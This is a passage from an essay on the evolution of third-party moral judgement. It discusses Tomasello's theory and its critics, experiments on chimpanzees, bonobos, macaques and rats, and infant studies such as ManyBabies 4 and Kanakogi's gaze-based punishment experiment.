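Tomasello thinks two pressures turned loose pools of hunting partners into cultures. Groups had to defend themselves against other groups, and as populations grew, they split into bands that still regarded themselves as one people. A person could now meet strangers from his own group and had to be able to recognise them as members. The best clues were how they spoke, prepared food and did other everyday things. Doing things in the usual way therefore became a sign of membership, and someone who did them differently risked exclusion. Parents had good reason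 to teach their children the local way, and skills accumulated over the generations.

*Shared Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) uses the term collective intentionality for acting and thinking as a group like this. Whereas joint intentionality connects two people through what they have done together, collective intentionality connects people who may never have met, through the conventions, norms and institutions they share. For instance, anyone who becomes chief may declare war but must consult the elders first. Many norms only help people coordinate or recognise one another, but those that engage the older feelings of sympathy and fairness become moral norms.

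The most important change for third-party judgement is in who may protest. A hunter who rebukes his partner speaks for the two of them. Tomasello describes norm enforcement as the same protest on a larger scale, in which someone who objects to a wrong done to another person represents the group. In the market, the difference would be between "You cheated me" and "We don't do that here". The objection becomes less personal because anyone who did the same would hear it too.

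Tomasello thinks this is partly why moral norms feel objective. They existed before any living member was born, they apply to "anyone who would be one of us", and people who ignore them can seem incapable of behaving rationally. Yet members also feel like co-authors of the norms, and therefore accept that others may condemn members for breaking them. Someone who breaks a norm can admit fault or appeal to another value the group shares, for example by explaining that he neglected a duty in order to save a drowning child. If he dismisses the criticism, he puts himself outside the group.

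This explains what an objector might be thinking better than it explains why objecting was worth the trouble. Tomasello says that good members must make sure others follow the norms. If people thought less of members who kept quiet, silence would harm those members, as it does under Stern Judging. But he does not work out when that harm would exceed the danger of speaking up. He mostly explains objecting by people's concern for the success of a group on which their lives depended.

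### The hunt and the ball game

All this closely resembles George Herbert Mead's account of the generalised other. Tomasello alludes to Mead when he argues that promises to oneself derive from promises to others, because a person learns to treat himself as "me" by watching how other people react to him. Like Mead, Tomasello also treats property as a social relation, so my owning a phone is a relation between you and me regarding the phone.

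In Mead's example of the ball player, a shared standard requires a whole team, whereas Tomasello thinks two people are enough, provided they can swap roles. Mead described a social process, to which Tomasello adds the evolutionary claim that selection prepared humans to take up first a partner's point of view and later a group's. He believes children still go through the same two stages, one before and one after the age of about three.

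Tomasello also tries to explain more about authority than Mead does. A catcher can know exactly what the team expects and still think the team is wrong. In Tomasello's theory, the group's view is supposed to carry weight with a person because it is also his own. His critics mostly doubt that he has explained how this could happen.

### Hunting without an "ought"

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that Tomasello has explained why humans cooperate but not why they have moral ideas. He breaks the first half of Tomasello's story, about hunting partners, into 32 steps and marks ten that describe early humans in terms such as respect, deservingness or guilt. He argues that the story works just as well without those ten. The hunters still propose hunts, see them through, protest at defectors, share the meat about equally and exclude anyone who did not help. Selection could have made them tend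 to do each of these things without ever thinking that anyone *ought* to.

Pettit agrees that it is natural to say such hunters respected each other. But people also say that a dog respects the neighbour's cat, or feels guilty about eating the children's chocolate, and they may be describing only a pattern of behaviour. Tomasello makes the stronger claim that early humans understood what respect and guilt involve. Pettit suspects that this claim is anachronistic and compares it to the anthropomorphism that Tomasello himself criticises in descriptions of apes.

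Pettit suggests that teaching might be a better source of "ought". Older people who wanted the young to take their instructions seriously could have presented these as what one ought to do, not merely as what they themselves wanted. Tomasello replies with an argument from the psychologist Jean Piaget. Adults have power over children, and a child who obeys them is only conforming. To hear "one ought to share" as more than an order, the child must already understand impersonal standards. Piaget thought children learn this from their equals, since none can force the others and they have to work out together how to get along.

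That is a reasonable objection to Pettit's alternative, but it does not answer his challenge. Tomasello has two replies that do. One is that moral ideas may have been part of human evolution even if someone can tell the story without them. This is true, but choosing between the two stories then requires other evidence. Most of that evidence comes from children, who use words like "must" to a partner from about the age of three, after years of hearing adults use them.

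His other reply starts from practical reasoning. Anyone who wants an antelope feels some pressure to do whatever will get him one. If he can't get one alone, he has to treat his partner well, so he feels pressure to do that too. This explains why fairness usually made sense for early hunters, but not why one of them would have thought it wrong to cheat when cheating made more sense.

Pettit's objection weakens Tomasello's explanation of impartiality less. The 22 steps that Pettit does not dispute include both the role ideals and the partners' awareness that they are interchangeable. A hunter could therefore have judged himself and his partner by the same standard before either had any notion of duty.

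### What a broken agreement breaks

Tomasello took the idea of joint commitment from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who thinks he uses it to explain too much. In her view, two people who commit to a walk together gain the standing to make demands on each other. If one turns round and goes home, the other may rebuke her. But Gilbert does not regard this standing as moral. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment*, a review of her essays, notes that she does not mean a moral commitment even when a single person commits herself to a plan. She accepts that moral ideas may properly apply once people have a joint commitment.

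The psychologist Melanie Killen, another of Tomasello's critics, raises a case that makes the distinction clearer. Two people agree to rob a bank, and one is to wait outside in the car. If he drives off early, his accomplice can complain that he broke their agreement, but few of us would say he had a moral duty to stay. Tomasello calls Gilbert's position "baffling". He argues that if I invite someone to rely on me and then let him down, I have harmed him, and nothing is more central to morality than harm. He replies to the robbery case that there is honour among thieves, and that the Mafia has a moral code for its own members. He wants to explain where moral feelings came from, whether or not outsiders approve of how people act on them.

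Gilbert's view raises a further difficulty, which this reply does not address. Only the people who made a commitment have the right to rebuke someone for breaking it. If the chaser abandons the hunt, a passing stranger has no right to tell him off. The stranger would have that right only if he and the hunters were all party to some larger commitment, and in Tomasello's history such commitments appear only with cultural groups. So joint commitment alone can explain the tourist's right to complain, but not that of the man behind her.

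Tomasello also draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes how people can act together without owing each other anything. If the first hunters were like Bratman's partners, Tomasello still has to explain where their obligations came from. If they were like Gilbert's, they could make demands on each other from the start, and he has assumed much of what he set out to explain. In *A Hard Choice for Tomasello*, Pettit (2020) presses him to choose between these two accounts.

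### Who gave the partners their authority?

Stephen Darwall's moral philosophy is the closest to Tomasello's, which makes his criticism particularly awkward. Darwall thinks that moral ideas already involve two people who recognise each other and make and acknowledge claims (Isern-Mas and Gomila, 2020, *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*). If a stranger steps on your foot, you wish he would move, but you also assume that you have the authority to demand it and that he can see this. Darwall calls this authority second-personal, and Tomasello borrowed the idea to describe hunting partners.

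Darwall objects that these partners must have had the authority before they could make a commitment. When one hunter asks another to join him, he has to treat the other as someone who may refuse. If he would force the other to come anyway, he is giving an order, not making an agreement. Tomasello therefore can't derive the partners' authority from their joint commitments without arguing in a circle. Darwall also thinks that a commitment between two people can't be a source of moral norms, because they can cancel it whenever they like and nobody else can settle a disagreement about what they promised.

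Tomasello now accepts the second objection, that a pair is not enough, and points out that early hunters belonged to a larger pool of possible partners. Someone who hunted with many people would carry over what he learned from one partner to the next. More importantly, two partners in a dispute knew that the rest of the pool would side with whoever had kept the commitment. Neil Roughley, a philosopher who follows Adam Smith on this point, suggests that there was often a real onlooker nearby whose feelings the partners could observe. Tomasello sees some merit in this but worries that it plays down the resentment that partners express directly to each other.

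This concession changes the theory more than Tomasello seems to recognise. In the original version, people first learned to protest on their own behalf and later on behalf of the group. In the revised version, the opinion of people outside the quarrel already supports the earliest commitments, so the first step relies on something very like third-party judgement. Tomasello also assumes that the pool would side with the partner who kept his word, though its members might have backed a friend or the stronger man. They would have had good reason to avoid a cheat as a future partner, but they could have done so without taking his victim's side.

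He says less about the circle. He thinks the first hunters did not need a fully universal outlook, only a tendency to generalise from one partner to another. He could also argue that authority grew out of practical necessity. A hunter who depended on a partner and could not force him to come had to wait for him to agree, whatever the hunter thought about his partner's rights. After enough refusals, the hunter might have begun to treat partners as entitled to refuse. This would break the circle, but it again requires the step that Pettit finds missing, from what people did to what they thought they ought to do.

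### Starting with the community, or with the parent

Isern-Mas and Gomila want to turn Darwall's analysis into an account of real human psychology. They also think Tomasello starts in the wrong place. A woman might help her friend because of what they mean to each other, or because that is how friends should treat one another, whoever they are. Isern-Mas and Gomila call the first a motivation to be partial and the second a motivation to be impartial. As they read him, Tomasello derives the second by generalising the first, from one partner to all partners and then to the whole group.

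They argue instead that impartial norms belonged to the community from the beginning. People who deal with many others come to expect certain behaviour from anyone, and get angry when someone disappoints them. Bystanders, who usually have ties to one of the parties, may back that anger or question it. Once people expect bystanders to step in, the original expectation has become a social norm. It becomes a moral norm when people anticipate the blame and feel guilty even if nobody says anything.

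This version avoids Darwall's circle because the standard is general before anyone feels bound by it. But it depends on bystanders who are already willing to intervene, and whose reactions are similar enough to produce a stable expectation. It also places no limit on what the norm may require. Isern-Mas and Gomila give the example of honour codes, which can oblige a man to kill. If he follows such a code whoever the offender is, he would count as impartial in their sense.

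van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart, in *Social interdependencies*, a preprint from 2026, return to pairs, but to much older ones. They look for the simplest forms of two things, a feeling that one ought to do something for another individual, and an expectation about how the other should behave. They find both in parental care. A bird must feel driven to bring food back even when it can't see or hear its young, and offspring protest when they get less than they want. Selection later reused the same mechanisms for bonds between relatives, then for mates and friends, and occasionally for whole groups. In all the early cases the actor is an interested party. Studies of animal morality tend to look at uninvolved bystanders, and van Schaik and colleagues think this means starting with something that evolved late.

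Tomasello also holds that obligations between two individuals came before those of a group, and he has conceded that shared care of the young probably mattered more than he had allowed. But a parent and an infant aren't interchangeable, and neither expects the other to do the same job. If van Schaik and colleagues are right, a sense of obligation existed long before any sense of equality, and impartiality came later. Hunting with a partner could still have produced it.

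But their evidence consists mostly of behaviour and hormones, so Pettit's question about the dog and the chocolate applies even more strongly to their birds and monkeys. They partly anticipate this by describing everything twice, once in terms of obligation and once in terms of motivation. The motivational description is easier to defend, but a motivation to feed one's young is not obviously moral.

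### Fair to one of us

Tomasello's theory explains agent-neutral standards within a group but, as he acknowledges, not equal consideration for people outside it. He says people may feel sympathy for outsiders who are suffering, but it isn't clear that they owe outsiders fairness unless they have come to count all of humanity as their own group. Roughley saw the exclusion of outsiders as a limitation that morality had to overcome. Tomasello replied that it is a core feature of morality. Hunters who refused meat to free-riders became peoples who favoured their own members over outsiders, and he thinks the idea of deserving something requires a contrast with people who don't deserve it.

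The parallel is weaker than Tomasello suggests, because a free-rider wants a share of something he did nothing to produce, while the tourist has handed over a twenty and wants her own money back. He may well be right about how people came to treat outsiders as undeserving, but by the hunters' reasoning she deserves her ten.

It is less clear how far the theory explains identity-blind judgement. The rule about giving the right change applies to the stallholder even if he is the brother of the man in the queue, and a loyal member of the group is supposed to enforce it. But Tomasello thinks the older obligations between individuals persisted alongside group norms. The two often conflict, as when a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save a dying relative, and Tomasello says only that the individual has to choose.

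The group can grow. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that foragers have long traded valuable goods such as obsidian knives with other groups and helped each other through famines, and they suggest that this dependence may underlie philosophers' idea of universal norms. Such dependence would give people a reason to be fair to neighbours whose help they might need in a bad year, but not to strangers who are only passing through.

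## Do other animals judge or police third parties?

Tomasello thinks people began to object on behalf of a whole group within the last few hundred thousand years, while van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart trace the feeling of obligation back to animals feeding their young. Researchers can test such histories by studying living apes. If chimpanzees, like humans, punish those who wrong others, our common ancestors probably did too. Otherwise, the behaviour probably developed after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, though chimpanzees might have lost it.

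Because a chimpanzee can't say whether it disapproves of a theft, researchers have to infer this from what it does to the thief, whom it prefers afterwards or how long it watches. All of these behaviours have other possible explanations.

### The thief and the trapdoor

Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, gave 13 captive chimpanzees the chance to punish a thief. The animals took turns as victim, thief and bystander, in three cages around a central space where they could see but not touch each other. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged* describes the procedure. The victim moved five sliders in a clear puzzle box until a piece of food dropped to the bottom. An experimenter then opened one flap that let the victim reach the food and another that gave the thief a rope to drag it away.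 The bystander could pull its own rope to open a trapdoor in front of the thief's cage, dropping the stolen food out of reach. The bystander could never get the food itself, so pulling the rope could only deprive the thief.

Bystanders sometimes opened the trapdoor, but no more often after a theft than when the experimenter had visibly taken the victim's food away. This comparison is needed because a chimpanzee may pull a rope out of boredom. Riedl and her colleagues had expected dominant animals to punish more, since they are the ones who break up fights, and had thought the victim's close relatives might too, but neither group did.

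When the stolen food was their own, dominant chimpanzees did punish subordinate thieves, so the apparatus was evidently not too difficult for them. Jensen, Call and Tomasello had already found, in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, that chimpanzees knocked food away from an animal that had stolen it from them, but not from one that had merely ended up better off. As victims, they therefore respond to what another animal did as well as to what they lost. Riedl and colleagues concluded that third-party punishment might have evolved only in the human lineage.

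The primatologist Frans de Waal accepts that the chimpanzees in this experiment could have punished on another's behalf, but doubts that their failure to do so shows much about their abilities. Chimpanzees rarely get the chance to remove another's food without getting any of it. Earlier experiments had suggested that chimpanzees don't spontaneously help or imitate each other, but better ones later found that they do. Keith Jensen, one of Riedl's co-authors, replied that science works by disconfirming hypotheses, and asked why there is so little evidence of third-party punishment if other animals are capable of it.

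Jensen's question is fair, but the trapdoor was also limited because it deprived the thief of the food without returning it to the victim, so a bystander who felt sorry for the victim couldn't use it to help. The loss of a piece of food may also be too small for a bystander to care about. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees don't readily punish theft from others in this way, but weaker evidence that they never care, as bystanders, how others behave.

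### Breaking up fights

In many primate species, an uninvolved animal sometimes stops a fight. Primatologists call this policing, usually only when the intervention favours neither side. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* describes an experiment in which Flack and colleagues temporarily removed the animals that policed a captive group of pigtailed macaques. The remaining animals bit each other more often and fought more intensely. The removed animals may also have kept the peace simply by being strong and present, but the result suggests that a few powerful individuals can make a large difference to a group.

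Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, counted impartial interventions by third parties in four zoos. They studied the group at Gossau in Switzerland most closely, for nearly 600 hours. The zoo had recently introduced three females, and a young male, Dig, was displacing the alpha male, Ces.

| Group | Conflicts | Policed | Who intervened |
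|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau (unstable) | 438 | 15.8% | Two high-ranking males |
| Basel (unstable) | 66 | 6% | Two high-ranking males |
| Chester (unstable period) | 4,000 | 0.2% | High-ranking females, a large mid-ranking male |
| Chester (stable period) | 256 | 0% | – |
| Arnhem (unstable period) | 376 | 2.7% | High-ranking males and females |
| Arnhem (stable period) | 365 | 0.8% | High-ranking males and females, a young male rising in rank |

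Altogether, uninvolved animals policed about 93 of 5,501 conflicts, fewer than 2%, and 69 of those cases come from Gossau. The rates differ between zoos partly because observers counted differently. In 31 of the Gossau cases, a male only walked up to the fight and stood nearby, whereas the figures for Chester and Arnhem include only physical interventions. Without those 31 cases, the rate at Gossau falls to 8.7%, still much higher than at Chester or Arnhem.

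When the Gossau males intervened, they usually ran between the fighters or stood close by. They stopped 60 of the 69 fights immediately and were attacked only once. Unlike the man in the queue at the market, a powerful chimpanzee risks so little by policing that the second-order free-rider problem hardly arises.

A chimpanzee that polices a fight is also impartial in a peculiar way, because it favours neither fighter but does not judge what either of them did. An intervention counts as policing only if the intervener does not direct aggression at one particular fighter, so policing never singles out whoever started the fight. Similarly, if the man in the queue ended the quarrel by pushing the tourist and the stallholder apart, he would favour neither of them, but she would still be ten short.

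The study's definition of policing also excludes partisan interventions. If Dig had joined a fight on a friend's side, the observers would have classed this as support. Such interventions are common in chimpanzees, and a count that leaves them out can't show how often a male chose to be even-handed when he could have helped a friend. The study found no clear effect of having a maternal relative in the fight, but its estimate was so imprecise that a relative's presence could have made policing several times more or less likely. *Impartial Chimps?*, a response to the study that draws on DeScioli and Kurzban's work, also questions whether a chimpanzee would turn on a close ally. In rhesus macaques, interventions that favour one side may also help to control conflict, according to *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*. If so, a group can have effective policing with very little impartiality.

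### Concern for the group, or for one's own rank

Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues compared three explanations of why chimpanzees police. Powerful animals may do it to keep the group stable, since everyone suffers when relationships break down. High-ranking males may do it to stop rivals from rising in rank, as male fallow deer seem to. Or males may be protecting newly arrived females, who might otherwise leave before mating with them. Only the first explanation predicts that powerful animals of both sexes will police, and that they will break up fights of every kind.

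At Gossau, the males broke up 38 fights between females, 27 between a male and a female, and four between males. This was roughly the same mix as in the group's conflicts overall, so the males were not just keeping the peace among females. But no female policed, and Dig tended to intervene preferentially in fights between males, so the researchers could not rule out that the males policed out of an interest in rank. They therefore turned to the other zoos, and found that high-ranking females policed at Chester and Arnhem. Across the four groups, animals policed fights between every combination of sexes. The researchers concluded that policing mainly serves to stabilise the group, and suggested that its motive might be "community concern", a wish to keep relations in the group peaceful.

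This is a reasonable reading, but much of the evidence also fits a dominant male's self-interest. The Gossau group had only three males, so when Dig broke up a fight between males, it was between his only two potential rivals, one of them the former alpha. Fights with more than two participants were by far the most likely to be policed. They threaten the peace more than other fights, but they are also where coalitions form, and a coalition can overthrow an alpha. Policing was also most common when ranks were unstable, which is when an alpha has most to fear from coalitions.

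The females are better evidence for community concern, but they policed only a handful of conflicts, including two of the 741 in Arnhem. The researchers also assumed that female chimpanzees tend not to compete for rank, yet two of the new females at Gossau sought and gained high rank.

Even if policing evolved because it stabilises groups, the animals need not care about stability. Jensen suggests that they may simply find fighting annoying. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues reply that noisy fights are frequent while policing is rare. Irritation alone therefore does not explain why chimpanzees police a few fights and ignore most, but neither does concern for the community.

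### When the victim is an infant

Killing an infant is much worse than stealing food, so bystanders who would ignore a theft might react to it. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, list reports of chimpanzees protesting or intervening when another chimpanzee attacked an infant in their group. They also mention an experiment by Rudolf von Rohr and others in which captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of infanticide than at videos of adults fighting. Some researchers see this as a sign that chimpanzees expect others not to harm infants.

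Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, thinks curiosity better explains why the chimpanzees stared at infanticide, because only one of them reliably became upset. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, a later study, gives him some support. It found that chimpanzees watched friendly scenes for about as long as unfriendly ones, so they don't seem to look longer at bad behaviour in general. However, infanticide is also rarer and more shocking than an ordinary quarrel, and an animal might well stare at it for that reason alone.

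Observations in the wild are no clearer. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a case from 2016 in which a male named Frank joined four females, chased one into the undergrowth and came out holding her six-day-old son. He killed the infant and partly ate him. The mother screamed at Frank, but none of the other three females intervened. They may not have cared, or they may have been afraid of him. A bystander's failure to act shows little about what it thinks, and the same is true of people in the crowd at an execution.

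### Preferring one stranger to another

An animal might judge a third party without punishing it, for instance by avoiding it later. Krupenye and Hare (2018), in *Bonobos prefer individuals that hinder others*, showed bonobos one figure that helped another and one that got in its way, then let them choose between the two in an unrelated situation. In the first experiment, which used animated figures, the 24 bonobos preferred the hinderer, whereas humans usually prefer the helper. Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos take hindering as a sign of dominance, and that dominant individuals make useful allies.

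If this is right, bonobos can learn about character from events that don't affect them, which is one of the abilities third-party judgement needs, but they use what they learn to find powerful friends. The weakest point is the inference from animated figures to real companions, since a bonobo that prefers a pushy cartoon character might still avoid a bully it has to live with.

Macaques have shown something closer to fairness. Philosophers and economists sometimes ask people to divide goods behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which share will be theirs, so that nobody can favour themselves. *Choices behind the veil of ignorance in Formosan macaques* (Lu, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) adapted this idea for monkeys. One monkey chose between two trays of grapes to be shared with another monkey. The first tray held two portions for each animal, and the second held three portions for one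 and one for the other. The experimenters then spun the chosen tray so that the monkey that chose was equally likely to get either share.

Both trays gave the chooser two portions on average. Choosers took the equal tray 23% of the time when alone and 34% of the time when a partner was present. The increase appeared in all 19 pairs, but these pairs involved only four choosers. Even with a partner present, they still chose the unequal tray about two thirds of the time.

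Lu and colleagues also tested how the monkeys reacted when they knew what they would get. Those that most disliked getting less than a partner showed the largest shift towards equal division. This makes sense because a monkey that gambles alone and loses gets one portion, but with a partner present it also has to watch the partner eat three. It can therefore choose equality without caring about its partner's welfare. The chooser also has a stake in the outcome, so this experiment has no third party.

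### Rats that restrain a mouse

The most surprising claim comes from Mikami, Kigami and colleagues (2024), in *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model*. A caretaker petted and played with 16 rats for 15 minutes almost every day after weaning, while another 16 had an ordinary laboratory upbringing. Each rat watched through a clear partition for three minutes while an unfamiliar mouse attacked another. The experimenters separated all three animals for two minutes, then removed the partitions.

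The ordinary rats kept away from fighting mice. The petted rats approached the attacker more often than the victim, and sometimes held it down with their forepaws, even though it often struck back. The attacker made fewer attacks while they were there, and was less likely to attack in the minute after they left. When the mice were peaceful, both kinds of rat behaved alike.

The evidence that this was punishment seems weak. The rats acted gently on an attacker that was still dangerous, so they may have been stopping a fight instead of penalising an earlier wrong. They also showed no special interest in the attacker during the two-minute pause. A separate test suggested that petted rats were less anxious, so they may just have been more willing to approach a commotion. Mikami and colleagues suggest that affectionate surroundings might produce such behaviour, in which case it would be weak evidence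 of what natural selection favoured in rats.

### What a cage leaves out

Experiments with food and a few caged animals can separate causes of behaviour that are hard to separate in a group. Riedl could compare a theft with a loss caused by the experimenter, and she knew the bystander would not get the food. At a zoo, an animal that attacks a thief may want the food or hold a grudge from the day before.

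But a cage also prevents most of what animals can do about a neighbour that steals, such as choosing another partner, recruiting an ally or waiting until the thief is alone. Suchak (2013) argues in *Chimpanzees Cooperate in a Competitive World* that testing primates in pairs eliminates partner choice and sharply reduces competition and freeloading. This would be a serious omission if punishment evolved to deal with freeloaders.

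Larger groups sometimes behave differently. *When the Boss Eats Last* reports an experiment by Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro in which chimpanzees could exhaust a shared resource by taking too much at once. Groups of four sustained it better than pairs did. Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* describes another experiment, in which chimpanzees cooperated 3,565 times in 94 hour-long sessions, about five times as often as they competed. That ratio implies roughly 700 competitive episodes. Uninvolved chimpanzees, usually dominant ones, intervened 14 times, or about once in every 50 episodes.

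These 14 cases are the most direct challenge to Riedl's conclusion, because they happened where some animals were trying to take food they had not worked for. But a dominant animal that intervenes in a squabble over food may be policing it, helping a friend or asserting its rank, and we cannot tell which from the count alone.

### Norms by degrees

Andrews and colleagues propose a graded comparison of norms in animals, whereas researchers often treat whether animals have norms as a yes-or-no question. They define a normative regularity as a pattern of behaviour that a community maintains socially, whether by penalties or by rewards such as inclusion and status. They compare these patterns on six dimensions: how the animals follow rules, how they understand behaviour, whether they act collectively, what motivates them, how they teach, and how they punish.

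Rule-following has five levels. At the first, a regularity emerges from the animals' shared biology. At the second, they learn it by simple reinforcement, and at the third, they represent it in something like a mental map or a plan of movement. The fourth level requires thoughts with a sentence-like structure. The fifth, which only humans are likely to reach, requires a public language to discuss and argue about the rule.

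At the lowest level, animals can penalise deviation severely without judging anyone. When Mormon crickets march in a swarm, they eat those that fall out of line, so every cricket has a strong reason to keep moving. Hunger is enough to explain this behaviour, without any disapproval of stragglers.

Gonzalez-Cabrera uses a simpler scheme with three gradients: how many individuals a norm covers, how far they follow it for its own sake, and how strongly they correct those who break it. He thinks apes would score low on all three. For example, a female who joins a new group may adopt its way of cracking nuts, but she need not think that everyone ought to do the same.

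Andrews and colleagues concede that the evidence for animal norms is only suggestive. For most of the examples they list, nobody knows what happens to an animal that behaves differently. Their scheme makes the dispute over whether chimpanzees have norms more precise, but can't settle it. Chimpanzees respond to wrongs against themselves and sometimes control fights between others, but there is no good evidence that an uninvolved chimpanzee penalises another for what it did to a third.

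### What each theory can claim

A lack of third-party punishment in chimpanzees would fit nearly every theory in this debate, so it would do little to distinguish them. Supporters of cultural group selection can say that chimpanzees lack the norms that make punishment useful. Boehm and Wrangham can point out that dominant chimpanzees punish subordinates, and that human coalitions had to reverse this. Tomasello can attribute the difference to joint commitment, but the bonobo result suggests that some interest in how others treat each other is older than the hunting partnerships he describes.

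The evidence for the reputation theories is more specific, but mixed. *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* reports that the presence of a high-ranking observer didn't affect whether 14 chimpanzees stole from or helped another. According to *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, chimpanzees also don't reward individuals they have seen benefit somebody else. But in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) found that chimpanzees offered more food when two of them competed for one partner's acceptance. Competition for partners may therefore be much older than concern for reputation, which favours Baumard, André and Sperber's explanation of fairness over those that depend on gossip.

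DeScioli and Kurzban can claim that chimpanzees mostly choose sides by friendship and strength, as their theory would expect of animals without shared rules. But the theory neglects policing, in which a bystander stronger than both fighters stops them without taking a side. If Boehm is right that humans got rid of their bullies, they may have lost their arbitrators too, which would have made a rule for choosing sides more useful. This is speculative, but it would connect two largely separate theories.

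The claim that third-party punishment is uniquely human would be in doubt if observers of an open group repeatedly saw uninvolved chimpanzees harm thieves at some risk to themselves, but leave alone animals of the same rank that had obtained the same food without stealing it. The punishers would have to gain neither food nor rank, and the victims of the theft could not be their relatives or allies. To show identity-blind impartiality as well, the punishers would have to treat friends who stole the same way as other thieves.

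## When do children begin to judge and punish on others' behalf?

If chimpanzees do not punish thieves on each other's behalf, human children must either have an evolved capacity that chimpanzees lack or learn the habit from the people around them. The age at which the behaviour appears is weak evidence for one or the other. Babies who judge how strangers treat each other before they can talk have had little time to learn to do so, which would suggest that selection prepared the capacity. Judgement that appears late, or that follows what the people around the child do, would suggest learning. The evidence is weak because babies learn a great deal in six months, and because traits that nobody teaches, such as adult teeth, can also appear late.

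Suppose children of different ages watch the stallholder cheat the tourist. A baby might like him less than the honest seller at the next stall. A toddler might stare because she expected him to treat all his customers alike. A three-year-old might tell him he is doing it wrong, and a six-year-old might give up some of her own sweets to make him lose his profit. These are different abilities, and a child can have such preferences and expectations for years without being able to protest or to give something up to punish a cheat.

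### The climber on the hill

In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that kept trying and failing to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. When an experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Younger babies seemed to share the preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes a later experiment in which a puppet dropped its ball, and one puppet gave it back while another took it away. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that had returned the ball, and three-month-olds looked at it more.

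For some years this was the best-known evidence that moral judgement begins in infancy. Other laboratories repeated the experiments with mixed results, so a large group of researchers, including Hamlin, agreed on a single procedure and ran it together as ManyBabies 4. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies and obtained usable data from 567, aged roughly five to ten months. Of the babies who watched the climber, 49% chose the helper. Other babies saw the same pushing done to a lifeless object, and 56% of them chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

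The psychologist Michael Frank, who took part in the project, considers two explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The earlier successes may have been false positives, or the result of some flaw in the original displays. Or the babies may have failed because of something peculiar to this version, such as films that ran too fast for them. The project tested many babies but used only one set of films, and Frank notes that results in projects of this kind tend to vary much more with the procedure than with the participants. He thinks both explanations remain possible. Even the second is not reassuring, because it means that a group of experts tried to produce the effect and failed.

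Taken together, studies still suggest that young children prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly to those who do the opposite. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a preprint that combines 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months, estimates that 64% have this preference. Studies with larger samples found smaller effects, as would happen if small studies were published mainly when they found an effect, though the analysis detected no such bias. The size of the effect also depended on whether the children watched a live show or a film.

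Even if 64% is right, it is far below the original 26 babies out of 28 (93%). At that rate, about ten babies in a group of 16 would choose the helper, which could easily happen by chance. The evidence now suggests a modest preference that appears in many studies but not in the largest, and that may shrink further. It would be unwise to base a theory of human evolution on it.

### A stone that falls where the baby looks

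Preferring helpers is different from wanting hinderers to suffer. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) tested whether eight-month-olds would act to harm an attacker. An eye tracker followed each baby's gaze across a screen that showed two cartoon shapes with eyes. If the baby looked at one of them for half a second, a stone fell and crushed it. After ten rounds, the baby watched a film in which one shape repeatedly hit and crashed into the other, and then had ten more rounds with the stone. After the film, the odds that a baby would look at the attacker, and so crush it, roughly doubled.

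A baby might stare at an attacker for many reasons, so the researchers changed the procedure in three further experiments and then repeated the first. Each experiment tested 24 new babies. The last column of the table compares how well the data fit a change in looking with how well they fit no change.

| Experiment | What was different | Looks at the attacker after the film | Strength of the evidence |
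|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | More | 2.5 to 1 for a change |
| 2 | The falling object landed softly | No clear change | 3.7 to 1 against |
| 3 | The stone hit the shape the baby looked at only half the time | No clear change | 4 to 1 against |
| 4 | The shapes had no eyes and seemed less alive | No clear change | 1.7 to 1 against |
| 5 | Same as the first | More | 24 to 1 for a change |

The second and third experiments are fairly persuasive controls. Babies did not look more at the attacker in the second, which suggests that they weren't just finding it interesting to look at. Nor did they in the third, where their gaze no longer decided who was hit, which suggests that they weren't simply expecting something bad to happen to it. The fourth experiment, which was supposed to show that babies were reacting to an attack and not just to an unpleasant collision, is much weaker. The evidence barely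 favours "no change", and the result does not differ reliably from those of the first and fifth experiments. Kanakogi and colleagues suspect that some babies still took the eyeless shapes for living things. They also accept that a baby may have thought that one shape had been squashed and it was now the other's turn.

The fifth experiment is reassuring, but the same team ran it with the same films. Given how the hill-climber experiment fared when other laboratories repeated it, a replication by unconnected laboratories with different films would be much stronger evidence than another from the original laboratory.

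Kanakogi and colleagues infer from the babies' age that people punish for its own sake, and not because they have learned to or want a good reputation. If the result holds, it is fair to infer that the urge to punish isn't learned. But the theory that punishment signals trustworthiness explains why that urge spread, and it could be true even if people punish without thinking about their reputation. The babies also punished only by looking at a cartoon, which took nothing from them and couldn't hit back, so the experiment leaves out the sacrifice and risk that make punishment hard to explain.

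### Expecting fair shares

Much of the other work on infants concerns how they react when someone divides things between two others. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) review this work in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* and argue that babies may have a rudimentary concept of justice. Most of these experiments rely on babies looking longer at events they did not expect. In a typical one, a cartoon animal hands out strawberries to two others, and the babies look longer if one gets more than the other. Some studies find this at four months.

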